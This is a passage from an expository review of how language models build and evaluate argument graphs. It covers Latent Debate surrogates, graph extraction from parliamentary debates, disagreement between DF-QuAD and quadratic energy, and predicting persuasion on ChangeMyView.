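Chen and colleagues next measure whether each hidden state leans towards "True" or "False". A language model uses a table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to turn its final layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues apply the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". The resulting score runs from −1 to 1, with positive numbers leaning towards "True" and negative numbers towards "False".

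They then multiply this number by a weight for how much the token contributes to the sentence's meaning, and use the product as the base score. The weights come from a separate model that measures sentence similarity, so this part of the graph does not come from the model under study.

Within each layer, an arrow runs from each token's hidden state to the next token's. The last state in each layer also has an arrow to the last state in the layer above. An arrow represents support if the two states it links lean the same way, and attack if they lean opposite ways.

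To update a state, Chen and colleagues add up the final strengths of everything with an arrow to it and call the total E. The rule is then

**final strength = tanh(E) + base score × (1 − tanh(|E|))**

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the last state in a layer has a base score of 0.4. The state to its left has a strength of 0.3 and the state below it has a strength of −0.5, so E is −0.2. Since tanh(0.2) is about 0.197, the final strength is −0.197 + 0.4 × 0.803, or about 0.12. The state still leans towards "True", but much less than before. The program repeats this until it reaches the last token in the top layer of the graph, and the sign of that state's final strength is the surrogate's answer.

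The labels "attack" and "support" matter less in Latent Debate than in DF-QuAD, where relabelling a single support as an attack can reverse the verdict. Latent Debate derives each label from the signs of the two states' strengths, and its formula adds up those strengths whatever the label. An attack arrow therefore means that the two strengths have opposite signs, not that one state counteracted the other inside the network, as a negative weight would indicate in SpArX.

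Most of the arrows don't match the network's connections either. A language model computes each hidden state from states at the same and earlier positions in the layer below, and states in the same layer do not feed into each other. For Llama-8B with six tokens, the graph has 155 arrows within layers and 30 between layers, so more than four fifths of its arrows have no direct counterpart in the model.

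### How often the graph and the model agree

Chen and colleagues measure faithfulness by how often the graph gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct. They use six sets of 500 claims. Three contain statements about common sense, invented or real facts, and companies, and the other three contain true-or-false claims made from questions in existing tests.

The graph did best with Llama-13B, matching the model on 93.6 to 99.6 per cent of claims, depending on the set. A majority vote among the hidden states, with no graph, matched the model on 84.2 to 98.2 per cent. With Llama-8B, the graph was within about one point of the majority vote on four of the six sets and led by 11 and 9 points on the other two. With Mistral-7B, the graph did better than the vote on three sets and worse on three.

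The table adds some other comparisons that Chen and colleagues ran and gives the mean agreement over the six sets. The single hidden state is the last token's state in the top layer of the graph, before the formula updates it.

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| Average of the states | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| Graph without token weights | 80.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
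| Full graph | 83.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Single hidden state | 87.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

For Llama-8B and Mistral, the graph beat averaging only when it used token weights, which another model supplied. The best evidence for the graph comes from Llama-13B, where the unweighted graph beat the average by five points.

The last row is less favorable to the graph, because one hidden state agreed with the model more often than the whole graph did in 11 of the 18 pairings of a model with a set of claims. This is unsurprising, since that state is one layer away from the model's answer. Chen and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair because a single state leaves out the internal structure they want to represent. That is reasonable, but it implies that agreement alone can't show whether an explanation is good. They also acknowledge as a limitation that their faithfulness results have no significant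 advantage over simpler methods such as looking at a single state.

### What agreement leaves untested

Chen and colleagues say an ordinary surrogate only has to give the same outputs as the model, while a "structured" surrogate like theirs should also approximate the model's internal organisation. Their experiments test only whether the outputs match. The experiments include no equivalent of SpArX's structural unfaithfulness measure, which compares values inside the surrogate with values inside the original.

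A surrogate can match a model's answers but reach them in a different way, as ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS may have done. On one set of claims, the graph for Llama-8B agreed with the model 77 per cent of the time, so for nearly a quarter of the claims it explained an answer that the model didn't give. A user can at least see these mismatches. Matching answers are harder to judge, because the user can't tell from them whether the graph and the model reached the answer in the same way.

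An experiment in *Latent Debate* shows that a graph's agreement with a model can be a misleading guide to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues tried other ways of linking the states. One layout kept the existing arrows and added an arrow from every state to the state at the same position in the next layer. Language models do have these connections, so the new layout should be more faithful, but average agreement fell from 84.3 to 58.6 per cent. The densest layout scored 47.8 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. Chen and colleagues take these results as support for their simple layout, but they are also evidence that a graph can agree with a model more often when it represents the model's connections less faithfully.

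In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues read the hidden states with the tuned lens instead of using the unembedding matrix directly. The tuned lens adds a step that other researchers trained to make earlier layers predict what the final layer will produce. On three sets of claims, it raised average agreement from 86.6 to 93.2 per cent, but graphs built with it were much worse at revealing when the model was wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training may have distorted what the middle layers contain by pulling it towards the final answer. If so, the tuned lens gave a less accurate picture of those layers despite the higher agreement.

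A more direct test would be to alter a hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes as the graph implies, since, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues, only causal intervention can establish which components drive a model's computations. Chen and colleagues report no such test. In their impact statement, they call their methods diagnostic and not "definitive explanations of model reasoning". Their abstract is less cautious, and describes the surrogate as faithful because its predictions are consistent with the model's.

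### Disagreement inside the model as a warning

The better argument for using hidden states is that they contain information missing from the model's answer. For example, Llama-8B accepted the false claim that J is the most commonly used letter in written English. Its answer showed no doubt, but many of its hidden states leaned towards "False".

Chen and colleagues tested whether such disagreement could expose wrong answers in general. They summarised each graph with five kinds of measurement, such as the number of attacks and how widely the strengths varied, and trained a simple classifier on them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier averaged 0.82 over the six sets. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the same question several times and looks for inconsistent answers, scored 0.59. SAPLMA, an older method that trains a classifier on hidden states without building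 a graph, also scored 0.82.

The tie with SAPLMA suggests that the useful information is in the hidden states and that the graph is one way to extract it. The individual measurements also suggest this. The variation among base scores, which does not depend on the arrows or the update formula, was the best of the five, scoring 0.77 by itself. The variation among final strengths, after the formula had run, scored 0.71. The number of attacks, the most recognisably argumentative measurement, scored 0.58.

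One advantage of a graph over SAPLMA is that people can inspect its measurements. Chen and colleagues found that disagreement in the middle layers was the strongest sign of a wrong answer, which would be harder to see in a classifier trained on thousands of raw numbers. However, this finding shows when the model tends to go wrong, not why it gave a particular answer.

### Arguments that nobody made

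Chen and colleagues say that their "arguments" are arguments only in a metaphorical sense. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to understand a debate.

Suppose a language model reads the carbon tax debate and then has to judge whether the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions is true or false. For Llama-8B, Latent Debate would produce a graph with 186 nodes. Each node would be a hidden state at one of the last few tokens, most of which belong to the question at the end of the prompt, and none would be the point about costs or the point about revenue. The conservatives could learn from the graph that the twelfth layer leaned towards "False" at the word "or", but they could not find their own argument, check whether the model had understood it or see whether anyone had answered it.

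This approach would not help the hedging speaker. Her "probably" might well have affected the hidden states, but a lean towards "False" looks the same whether it comes from her wording, her party or the quality of her point. The word clouds that Albini and colleagues used could have connected part of the network to the words that activated it. Latent Debate has no equivalent, because it represents every state only as a lean towards one of two answers.

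Users also lose the ability to contest the result. Unlike in an ArgLLM, changing a base score in Latent Debate can change only the surrogate's answer, not the model's. Chen and colleagues prove that Latent Debate's formula responds predictably to such changes, but that guarantee helps very little if a user disputes the verdict.

The method is also limited in practice because it needs access to hidden states. Chen and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download. An analyser that sends its arguments to a commercial model such as GPT-4o mini gets back text but no internal states, so it can't build the graph this way.

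An analyser could perhaps combine the two kinds of graph, keeping a readable graph of the debate and using the model's hidden states to flag base scores that look unreliable. Latent Debate cannot yet do this because it handles only true-or-false answers, whereas a base score can be anything from 0 to 1. Its classifier also learned to spot errors by training on claims known to be true or false, but debate arguments have no known correct strengths to train on.

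## Does the extracted graph match the debate?

A readable graph of the carbon tax debate helps the greens and the conservatives only if it represents what they argued. The table gives the claim's final strength under DF-QuAD when the language model makes one mistake building the three-argument graph.

| What the language model does | Claim's final strength |
|---|---|
| Labels both arguments correctly | 0.76 |
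| Misses the attack | 0.94 |
| Misses the support | 0.28 |
| Labels the support as an attack | 0.056 |
| Labels the attack as a support | 0.976 |
| Adds an irrelevant remark as an attack of strength 0.5 | 0.70 |

Two of these mistakes reverse the verdict. The missed attack doesn't reverse it, but may be the hardest to notice, because nothing in the graph shows that an argument is missing. A reader would have to go back to the transcript to find it, which is work the system is supposed to save them.

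Mistakes further from the claim usually do less damage. For example, the reply that the government can return the money to households has a strength of 0.5 and raises the claim to 0.85. If the model mislabels this reply as support for the argument about costs, that argument rises from 0.6 to 0.8, cancels out the point about revenue and leaves the claim at 0.70. This error lowers the claim by 0.15, while mislabelling the point about revenue lowers it by about 0.70.

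### Labelling a pair of statements

Many published accuracy figures come from tests in which someone has already found the arguments and decided what to compare them with, so the model only has to choose a label.

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, tested ten models on two collections of this kind. UKP contains sentences on eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and the model must decide whether each sentence argues for the topic, against it, or makes no argument. Args.me comes from debate websites and pairs each argument with a thesis that it either supports or opposes. GPT-5.2 scored highest with ordinary prompts, at 78.0 per cent on UKP and 91.9 per cent on Args.me.

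Args.me is easier partly because it has only two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. UKP has a third label, for sentences with no argument, and the models' most common mistake was to treat such sentences, like the irrelevant remark in the table above, as arguments. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that a prompt to look for arguments leads models to find too many. Asking the question in four different ways and taking the most frequent answer helped a little, raising GPT-5.2 to 80.4 per cent on UKP and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to 82.1 per cent.

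A debate graph also needs to show which arguments attack or support those of other speakers. Alfano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gorur, Rago and Toni as evidence that language models detect these relations better than earlier methods did. Some researchers fine-tune a model, training it on labelled examples of the task. Bąba and Chudziak regard fine-tuned models, including those in a 2025 paper by Cabessa and colleagues, as the best of the systems that learn from labelled data.

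Fine-tuning on existing datasets may not carry over to a new kind of debate. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Eoghan Cunningham and colleagues tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. A small Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on eight existing datasets chose the right label for 21 per cent of pairs, which is worse than picking one of the three labels at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special training, was right for 74 per cent, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for 68 per cent. The fine-tuned model was also much smaller, so its training doesn't fully explain its poor result. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference to Haiku 4.5's accuracy, but lowered Qwen3 30B's from 64 to 45 per cent.

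Stronger models have appeared since, but they may not score much higher, because people disagree about the right labels. Two coders with expertise in EU politics labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 76.6 per cent of pairs, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may limit what any automatic method can achieve.

The limit is probably higher than 76.6 per cent, though. When the two coders disagreed, the third presumably sided with one of them in most cases. If so, the two coders matched the final label about 88 per cent of the time on average, clearly more often than Sonnet's 74 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the coders, since their own votes helped decide the final labels.

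Overall accuracy can also hide a failure to find attacks. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a collection of political dialogue from the 2016 American election that contains 3,083 supports and 650 attacks. A program that labelled them all as supports would be 83 per cent accurate, but its graphs would contain no disagreement.

### Building a whole graph from raw text

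A system that starts with a transcript has to find the arguments before it can label anything. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this makes the task. Their program prompts a language model to list the statements that matter to the argument and identify the main conclusion. It then prompts for the statements that support or attack that conclusion, repeats this for each statement it finds, and finally tries to place any that are left over.

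They ran the program on medical trial abstracts and student essays, first with only the raw text and then with the correct list of statements supplied. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for finding which statements are linked.

| Texts | From raw text | With statements supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 20.8 | 51.5 |
| Student essays | 0.4 | 22.9 |

The score of 0.4 is so low in large part because a statement counted only if it matched the annotators' version exactly. If the annotators had marked "a carbon tax increases costs for households and firms" and the program had stopped at "costs", it would have got no credit for the statement or for any link involving it. An older system by Morio and colleagues, trained on labelled datasets, scored 55.7 on the essays from raw text, so a system can learn where the annotators' boundaries fall, though users may not care about them.

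Pirozelli and colleagues also had people compare the program's graphs with diagrams of 42 short arguments from a textbook, this time ignoring small differences in wording. The program found the main conclusion in 92.5 per cent of cases. Among arguments where it had found at least two of the right statements, 80.6 per cent of the links were correct. Two annotators gave the graphs an average of 2.92 out of 3 for including only what the text supported. These results are much better, but the textbook arguments are tidier than most debate speeches. They average only about 330 characters, and their author wrote them to teach people how arguments are built.

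Longer debates have more pairs of arguments to label, so there are more chances for mistakes. Ten arguments make 45 pairs, and a model that labelled 74 per cent of them correctly would get about a dozen wrong. The smallest of the three debates in the European Parliament study has 107 arguments, or 5,671 pairs. At Haiku's 68 per cent accuracy, about 1,800 labels would be wrong. Not every mistake changes the result, as Cabrio and Villata's early experiment suggested, but nobody could check that many labels by hand. Sanayei and colleagues avoided the problem by using NoDE's hand-labelled graphs when they tested language models as debate judges.

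Language models also tend to draw too many arrows. In the ten debates that Alfano and colleagues wrote, their system labelled 45.6 per cent of the possible pairs as attacks and 34.7 per cent as supports, or about 36 arrows in a debate of ten arguments. People do not usually attack or support nearly everything said before them. A graph this dense can't be a tree, so the contestability guarantees that Freedman and colleagues proved for DF-QuAD would not apply to it. The system used the most lenient cut-off. A stricter one would produce fewer arrows, but the designers would have to decide how strict to make it.

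Alfano and colleagues compared this method, which finds relations from the probabilities the model gives each label, with prompting the model for an answer. They counted how often each method found speakers attacking themselves or supporting their opponents, and treated such relations as signs of error.

| | Using label probabilities | Prompting for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks aimed at the same speaker | 7.2% | 17.8% |
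| Supports given to another speaker | 1.1% | 14.9% |

The first column looks more sensible, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right. The first method's prompt names the person who made each argument, so the model could score well by always labelling a speaker's arguments as supporting each other and attacking their opponents'. Debaters sometimes make concessions, though. A conservative might say, "The tax would cut emissions, I grant you, but pensioners would pay for it." The first half supports the greens' claim, and a system that labels by speaker would label it an attack or omit it.

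The same text can also produce different graphs each time a model is run. When Pietroń and colleagues gave models the same sentence and prompt three times, the larger models mostly repeated their labels. But Pirozelli and colleagues found that whole graphs varied considerably between runs, and they suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent. That graph may not be the most accurate, especially if the speaker was muddled.

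### Why there may be no single correct graph

Even a perfect reader would have to make choices that the transcript does not settle. According to Gemechu and colleagues, argument is hard for language models because it relies on context, implicit assumptions and value judgements. These also make it hard for people.

The conservatives' sentence about costs is consistent with two unstated assumptions, and the arrow from costs to emissions in the carbon tax graph is correct under only one of them. They may have assumed only that governments should not make households poorer, in which case the arrow is a mistake. Or they may have assumed that firms facing higher costs would move their factories to countries without a carbon tax and go on polluting there, in which case they were disputing the claim about emissions and the arrow is right.

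Pirozelli and colleagues try to recover such assumptions by prompting the model for whatever would make each step of the argument work. In one example, a teacher "will have to approve all students" because the college doesn't want to lose their fees, and the program adds the unstated premise that the teacher has to do what the college's board wants. Two annotators rated these additions 2.86 out of 3 on average. A premise that makes the argument work is usually the right one in a textbook exercise. In a debate, though, adding it attributes to the speaker something she never said, and she may have left it out because she would rather not defend it, or may have had a different premise in mind.

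Sarcasm causes a related problem. If a conservative says, "Wonderful, another tax, that will surely cool the planet," a literal reading supports the claim that the tax reduces emissions. The speaker meant the opposite, so labelling the remark as support would raise the claim's strength when the remark should lower it. Pietroń and colleagues report that all the models they tested had trouble detecting implicit criticism. Alfano and colleagues note that an ordinary QBAF cannot record that a sentence was sarcastic, and propose storing such details in a database alongside the graph. Users could then search for sarcastic arguments, but the formula would still use only the arrows and numbers.

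Expert readers also disagree. In the European Parliament study, the coders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 on some topics and 0.30 on others. Cabrio and Villata's annotators reached 0.7, but they labelled entries that website users had already separated and sorted. Readers can disagree about where one argument ends and the next begins, too. Pirozelli and colleagues' program often merged two sentences that the textbook had kept apart, and they accept that both versions could be valid. The choice still changes the score under DF-QuAD, where splitting the point about costs in two lowers the emissions claim from 0.76 to 0.67.

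It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a careful reader could have drawn the graph than whether it is correct. This lower standard still leaves a problem for any system that reports a single verdict. If two careful readers would draw different graphs, and the formula accepts the claim on one and rejects it on the other, the verdict depends on which reader's graph the network's graph happens to resemble.

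### What automatic checks can catch

Many systems that build argument graphs use one language model to produce the graph and a second to review it. Bąba and Chudziak tested how well this review catches structural defects. They took 112 human-drawn graphs of short texts and damaged copies of them in four ways: removing a required field, giving two items the same identifier, pointing an arrow at something that doesn't exist, or making a chain of supports loop back on itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed 404 damaged graphs and the 112 originals, three times each.

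The language-model reviewer caught every duplicate identifier and every broken arrow in all three runs, as well as 97 per cent of the loops and 93 per cent of the missing fields. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8 per cent), and for 6.2 per cent of the correct graphs it gave different verdicts on identical inputs. A simple program that checked the same rules made none of these mistakes and took about a thousandth of a second, compared with nearly three seconds for the language model.

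Some of the false objections arose because the reviewer mistook exceptions for supporting statements. An exception is a statement that blocks an argument if it is true. The reviewer objected to 13.8 per cent of the graphs with exceptions but only 5.6 per cent of those without. The error is much like mistaking an attack for a support in the carbon tax debate, but here the model meant to catch mistakes made it.

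Bąba and Chudziak propose checking graphs in layers, with the cheapest and most reliable method first:

- Exact checks confirm that the graph has all its required parts, contains no forbidden loops and uses wording that appears in the source.
- A solver, which is a program that applies rules such as Dung's, then tests whether the graph can be evaluated and flags it if the main claim is defeated or undecided.
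- A language model reviews what remains, such as whether the graph fits the text, and several models debate the cases where the system is unsure.
- A person decides anything still unresolved.

The order is sensible, since finding duplicate identifiers doesn't require an unreliable reviewer. But the layers with guarantees cannot verify that a graph means the same thing as the text. Suppose the network wrongly marks the greens' point about revenue as an attack on their own claim. The graph still passes the exact checks, because every field is present, every arrow leads somewhere, there are no loops, and the wording matches the transcript.

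The solver wouldn't help much either. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet built it, and its main warning sign, a defeated main claim, suits essays better than debates. If an essay's own argument defeats its main claim, the system has probably misread the essay, but a claim in a debate can lose fairly. Under Dung's rules, the emissions claim loses even in the correct graph because nobody answers the point about costs, so the solver could flag both the correct graph and the faulty one.

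That leaves the language-model reviewer and the person to catch arrows with the wrong meaning. The experiment can't show how well the reviewer would do this, because all the planted defects were structural. A related finding suggests that exact checks are unlikely to take over the job. When the designers gave the model a fixed list of permitted values for a field, it never used a value outside the list. They gave no list for the type of reasoning behind each argument, and the model entered something invalid in 24 of the 112 graphs. The exact checks had nothing to compare these values with. "Attack" and "support" are on a fixed list, but no list defines exactly when one remark attacks another.

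### Graphs of the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues use extracted graphs to test whether summaries of European Parliament debates preserve the reasoning. Members of the Parliament debate resolutions made up of numbered provisions. Each provision becomes a claim with a neutral base score of 0.5. The speakers' arguments start at 0.2 and attack or support the provisions or each other. An argument may respond only to a provision or to something said earlier. The researchers used Claude Haiku to label the relations, because it was cheaper than Sonnet, and DF-QuAD to compute the strengths.

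The researchers then had Sonnet and Haiku summarise two debates, extracted a graph from each summary, and compared each graph with the one from the full debate.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions within 0.1 of their strength in the debate | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

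A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84, but the graphs suggest large differences. In the second debate, for example, several provisions had strengths close to 0.5 in the full debate but around 0.9 in Haiku's summary. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the summaries left out much of the opposition and made contested proposals look popular.

That may well be true, but DF-QuAD would produce some of this pattern even if a summary kept the balance of arguments exactly. Suppose 30 arguments support a provision, 15 attack it, and nobody replies to any of them. If each argument has a base score of 0.2, the combined support is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 0.999, and the combined attack is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.965. Both are close to the maximum, so they nearly cancel and the provision ends at 0.52. Now suppose a summary keeps 6 supporters and 3 attackers,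 the same two-to-one balance. The combined support is 0.738, the combined attack is 0.488, and the provision ends at 0.62. Its strength has moved by more than 0.1, so it counts as misrepresented even though the summary kept the balance.

Sonnet's summary of the second debate may be partly an example of this. On average, 52 per cent of the arguments about a provision favoured it in the summary, compared with 50 per cent in the debate itself, yet most of the provisions' strengths changed by more than 0.1. An average can hide differences between provisions, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the formula.

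Extraction errors probably also account for some of it, since Haiku mislabelled about a third of the test pairs. One provision asks the Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation programme and report on its progress. For Haiku's summary, the remarks labelled as supporting this provision include one that the EU cannot isolate itself and must ensure economic growth, and another that Europe must invest in education and research. Neither has much to do with the programme, but both helped give the provision a strength of 0.89, compared with 0.47 in the full debate. Extracting a graph from the same debate several times would show how much strengths vary when the text stays the same, which would make a summary's score easier to interpret.

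Still, the graph shows those two supports, so any reader can see that they are doubtful, whereas a similarity score of 0.84 offers nothing comparable to object to.

### Where the starting numbers come from

Giving every argument in a speech the same base score means that a network does not have to judge each argument's quality, but someone still has to choose the score. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.2 because it gave reasonable results in early trials. They report that their main conclusions also held with 0.15 and 0.25. The ranking of the two models did hold, but individual figures changed more. For Sonnet's summary of the first debate, the share of provisions within 0.1 of their original strength was 37 per cent with a base score of 0.15 and 59 per cent with 0.25. Cunningham and colleagues also mention scoring an argument by how many times speakers made it, which would require a reliable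 way to recognise the same argument in different words.

Alfano and colleagues' system adjusts each argument's prompted rating for how predictable the argument's wording was. They argue that the adjustment is needed because prompted ratings are too alike to be informative. In an extended version of the carbon tax debate, with seven arguments, every prompted rating was 0.8 or 0.9. After the adjustment, the ratings ranged from 0.40 to 1. Across all ten debates, the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

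Random numbers would also be spread out, so the wider spread alone does not support Alfano and colleagues' claim that it is more meaningful. They have no human ratings to compare the scores with, and they used one small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, for everything except finding the arguments. Some of the changes look reasonable. Arthur's remark that "we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality for the people of Birmingham" fell from 0.9 to 0.40, and it is vague enough that a human reader might also mark it down. It is less clear why John's point about investing the revenue in renewable energy should rise to 1, a perfect score.

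The adjustment also affected the two speakers differently. John, who favoured the tax, and Arthur, who opposed it, both had average prompted ratings of about 0.83. After the adjustment, John averaged 0.87 and Arthur 0.65. John made the last three arguments, when the language model had more of the debate to base its predictions on, so the method may favour whoever speaks last. One debate isn't enough to establish that, but rearranging the speeches would be an easy way to test it.

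Alfano and colleagues also weight each arrow by the margin by which the model preferred its label. Uncertain labels then have little effect on the result, which could limit the damage from extraction errors, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the extended carbon tax debate, five of the six arrows to the main claim had weights above 0.9, so the weights would be of little use if any of those five labels were wrong.

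### When two formulas disagree

Even if the graph and the numbers were beyond dispute, the verdict could still depend on the formula. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both accept the claim on the original carbon tax graph, but their results diverge as one side makes more points, because only quadratic energy lets attacks add up without limit. The table shows how the results change as the conservatives add more objections, each with a strength of 0.6.

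| Objections to the claim | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

With three objections, the claim passes a threshold of 0.5 under DF-QuAD but fails it under quadratic energy. Under DF-QuAD, its score would never fall below 0.56, however many more objections the conservatives raised. The two formulas would also give opposite results if the network split the original one-sentence point about costs into three objections, about households, small firms and large firms, and gave each a score of 0.6.

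The formulas can disagree without a head start for the claim, too. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter of strength s and two attackers of strengths p and q. DF-QuAD accepts the claim if s is greater than the combined attack, p + q − pq. Quadratic energy accepts it if s is greater than p + q. They therefore disagree whenever

**p + q − pq < s ≤ p + q**

For two attackers of strength 0.5, this applies to every supporter stronger than 0.75. For example, a supporter of strength 0.8 brings the claim to 0.525 under DF-QuAD and 0.48 under quadratic energy.

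The two formulas differ in whether one strong argument should beat two middling ones. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the answer probably depends on whether the two middling arguments are really independent. The question could hardly arise in Freedman and colleagues' tests, where every claim had one argument on each side, but debates are rarely so even. A debate analyser could run both formulas and withhold its verdict when their results differ. Users would then at least know that the result depends on how to count arguments as well as on what the speakers said.

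## Does the computed verdict agree with audiences and with language-model judges?

Suppose the network analyzes the carbon tax debate correctly, and DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both accept the greens' claim, but a studio audience votes for the conservatives. The graph could not explain that vote, because whatever moved the audience led to the opposite result. The same would apply if a jury, or a language model asked directly who won, chose the conservatives.

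A disagreement doesn't show that the formula is wrong. Perhaps the conservatives had the more charming speaker, and a formula that ignores charm is a better standard than the audience. That depends on what the verdict is meant to be about, and there are three candidates:

- *Who persuaded?* The evidence is changed minds.
- *Who argued better?* The evidence is the opinion of judges who try to set aside their own views of the motion.
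- *What is true?* The evidence is whatever settles the question outside the debate.

The greens could argue better about carbon taxes, yet persuade nobody and turn out to be wrong. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter give the example of a doctor urging a patient to stop smoking. The doctor can win by every rule of argumentation while the patient keeps smoking.

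### Changed minds on ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster whose view changes awards a "delta" to the person who changed it, so the thread records whether anyone persuaded them. *Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) tested whether a gradual semantics could predict the deltas.

The study used 500 threads on health, migration, climate and European integration, half of them with a delta. One language model split the text into clauses, and another labelled pairs of clauses as support, attack or neither. Some threads produced graphs too small to use, leaving 384 threads, 202 of them with a delta. Together the graphs contain about 24,400 arguments and 48,200 relations.

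A formula then repeatedly updated each argument's strength based on the arguments connected to it in the graph, until the strengths settled. The system output "persuaded" if the final strength of the poster's main claim differed from its base score by at least 0.3. Bhargava and colleagues tried four ways of setting the base scores. They set every score to 1, used a trained model's rating of each argument's relevance to the main claim, used each argument's centrality in the graph, or combined relevance and centrality. A fifth version output "persuaded" if at least two of the other four did.

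They report two main measures. F1 combines precision (the share of threads marked "persuaded" that really had a delta) with recall (the share of delta threads that the system marked):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

AUC is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen delta thread higher than a randomly chosen thread without a delta. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

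| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on four counts | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Formula, every argument starting at 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Formula, vote of the four versions | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, given thread and graph | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-oss 20B, given thread and graph | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The abstract gives an F1 of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.56 for the system's "best configuration", but no single version achieved both. The vote had the best F1, but its AUC was close to that of random guessing. The version with equal base scores had the best AUC (95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 0.62), but its F1 was slightly below that of random guessing.

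The abstract also leaves out a logistic regression that Bhargava and colleagues trained on 100 other threads. Its only inputs were the number of direct attacks on the main claim, the total number of attacks, the ratio of supports to attacks and the number of arrows into the claim. It practically tied with the vote on F1 and had the highest AUC in the study, so counting the arrows worked about as well as running a semantics over them. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that their system moderately outperformed the regression, but in their results section they more accurately call the two broadly comparable.

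F1 is also a misleading measure here. A program that answered "persuaded" for every thread, without reading any of them, would have a precision of 202/384, or 0.53, and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 0.69, higher than any in the table. The language models' F1 scores are low mostly because the models rarely answered "persuaded". GPT-oss seems to have done so for only around one thread in ten. Their AUCs are close to what random guessing would give. Both are fairly small open models, so little can be inferred from their results about what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

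### What the claim's score was measuring

Bhargava and colleagues describe persuasion as a drop in the main claim's strength, but their published rule uses only the size of the change, so a large increase in strength also counts as a changed mind.

The formula shows how easily this can happen. Support and attack are the summed strengths of a claim's supporters and attackers, and S is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the settings they used, the strengths settle where

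**final strength = S((0.1 × base score + support − 3 × attack) / 0.2)**

Suppose a claim starts at 0.4 and has no attackers and one supporter, which starts at 0.8. The supporter settles at 0.60 and the claim at 0.96. Because the claim has moved by 0.56, the system reports that the poster changed their mind, although nobody disagreed with them. This can't happen when every argument starts at 1, because the claim can't rise any higher. It can happen in the other three versions, and so in the vote that produced the headline F1.

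In the version with equal base scores, an argument that starts at 1 and receives no replies settles at S(0.5), or 0.62. If that argument is the main claim, the drop of 0.38 is enough to count as persuasion. To avoid a "persuaded" verdict, the claim needs supporters that outweigh its attackers, with each attacker counted three times. If none of these arguments has replies, they all have a strength of 0.62, so the claim needs more than three supporters for every attacker. It ends at 0.62 with three supporters and one attacker, and at 0.97 with four and one. On such a graph the semantics amounts to counting supporters and attackers, which may be why four simple counts did just as well.

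Bhargava and colleagues found two common reasons for failure, one of which was that some threads had so many supports that they outweighed the attacks, however good the attacks were. Tripling the weight of attacks to correct this helped only marginally. The accuracy and F1 of the equal-score version imply that it answered "not persuaded" for about six threads in ten, so supports outweighed even tripled attacks in most threads, although the forum is devoted to disagreement. Part of the cause may be that the graph includes the opening post. Someone who gives eight reasons for an opinion may start the thread with eight supports, but those reasons are already part of what the poster believes and are no evidence that the belief will survive a challenge.

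The other failure was that influence faded along long chains. Suppose the claim has one supporter, which has its own supporter, and every argument starts at 1. The claim ends at 0.995. If a challenger then refutes the more distant supporter, the claim falls only to 0.974. The refutation has little effect in this graph, although a poster might well abandon a view because its deepest assumption turned out to be false.

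The task is also hard whatever the formula, because a delta depends on the poster's stubbornness and mood as well as on the arguments. Threads with a delta were also shorter, averaging 78 sentences against 108 for those without, so a program that measured only length might beat chance. The result is weak evidence against gradual semantics in general, but it gives no reason to think that a claim's computed strength predicts whether people change their minds.

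### Do language models rank arguments as the formula does?

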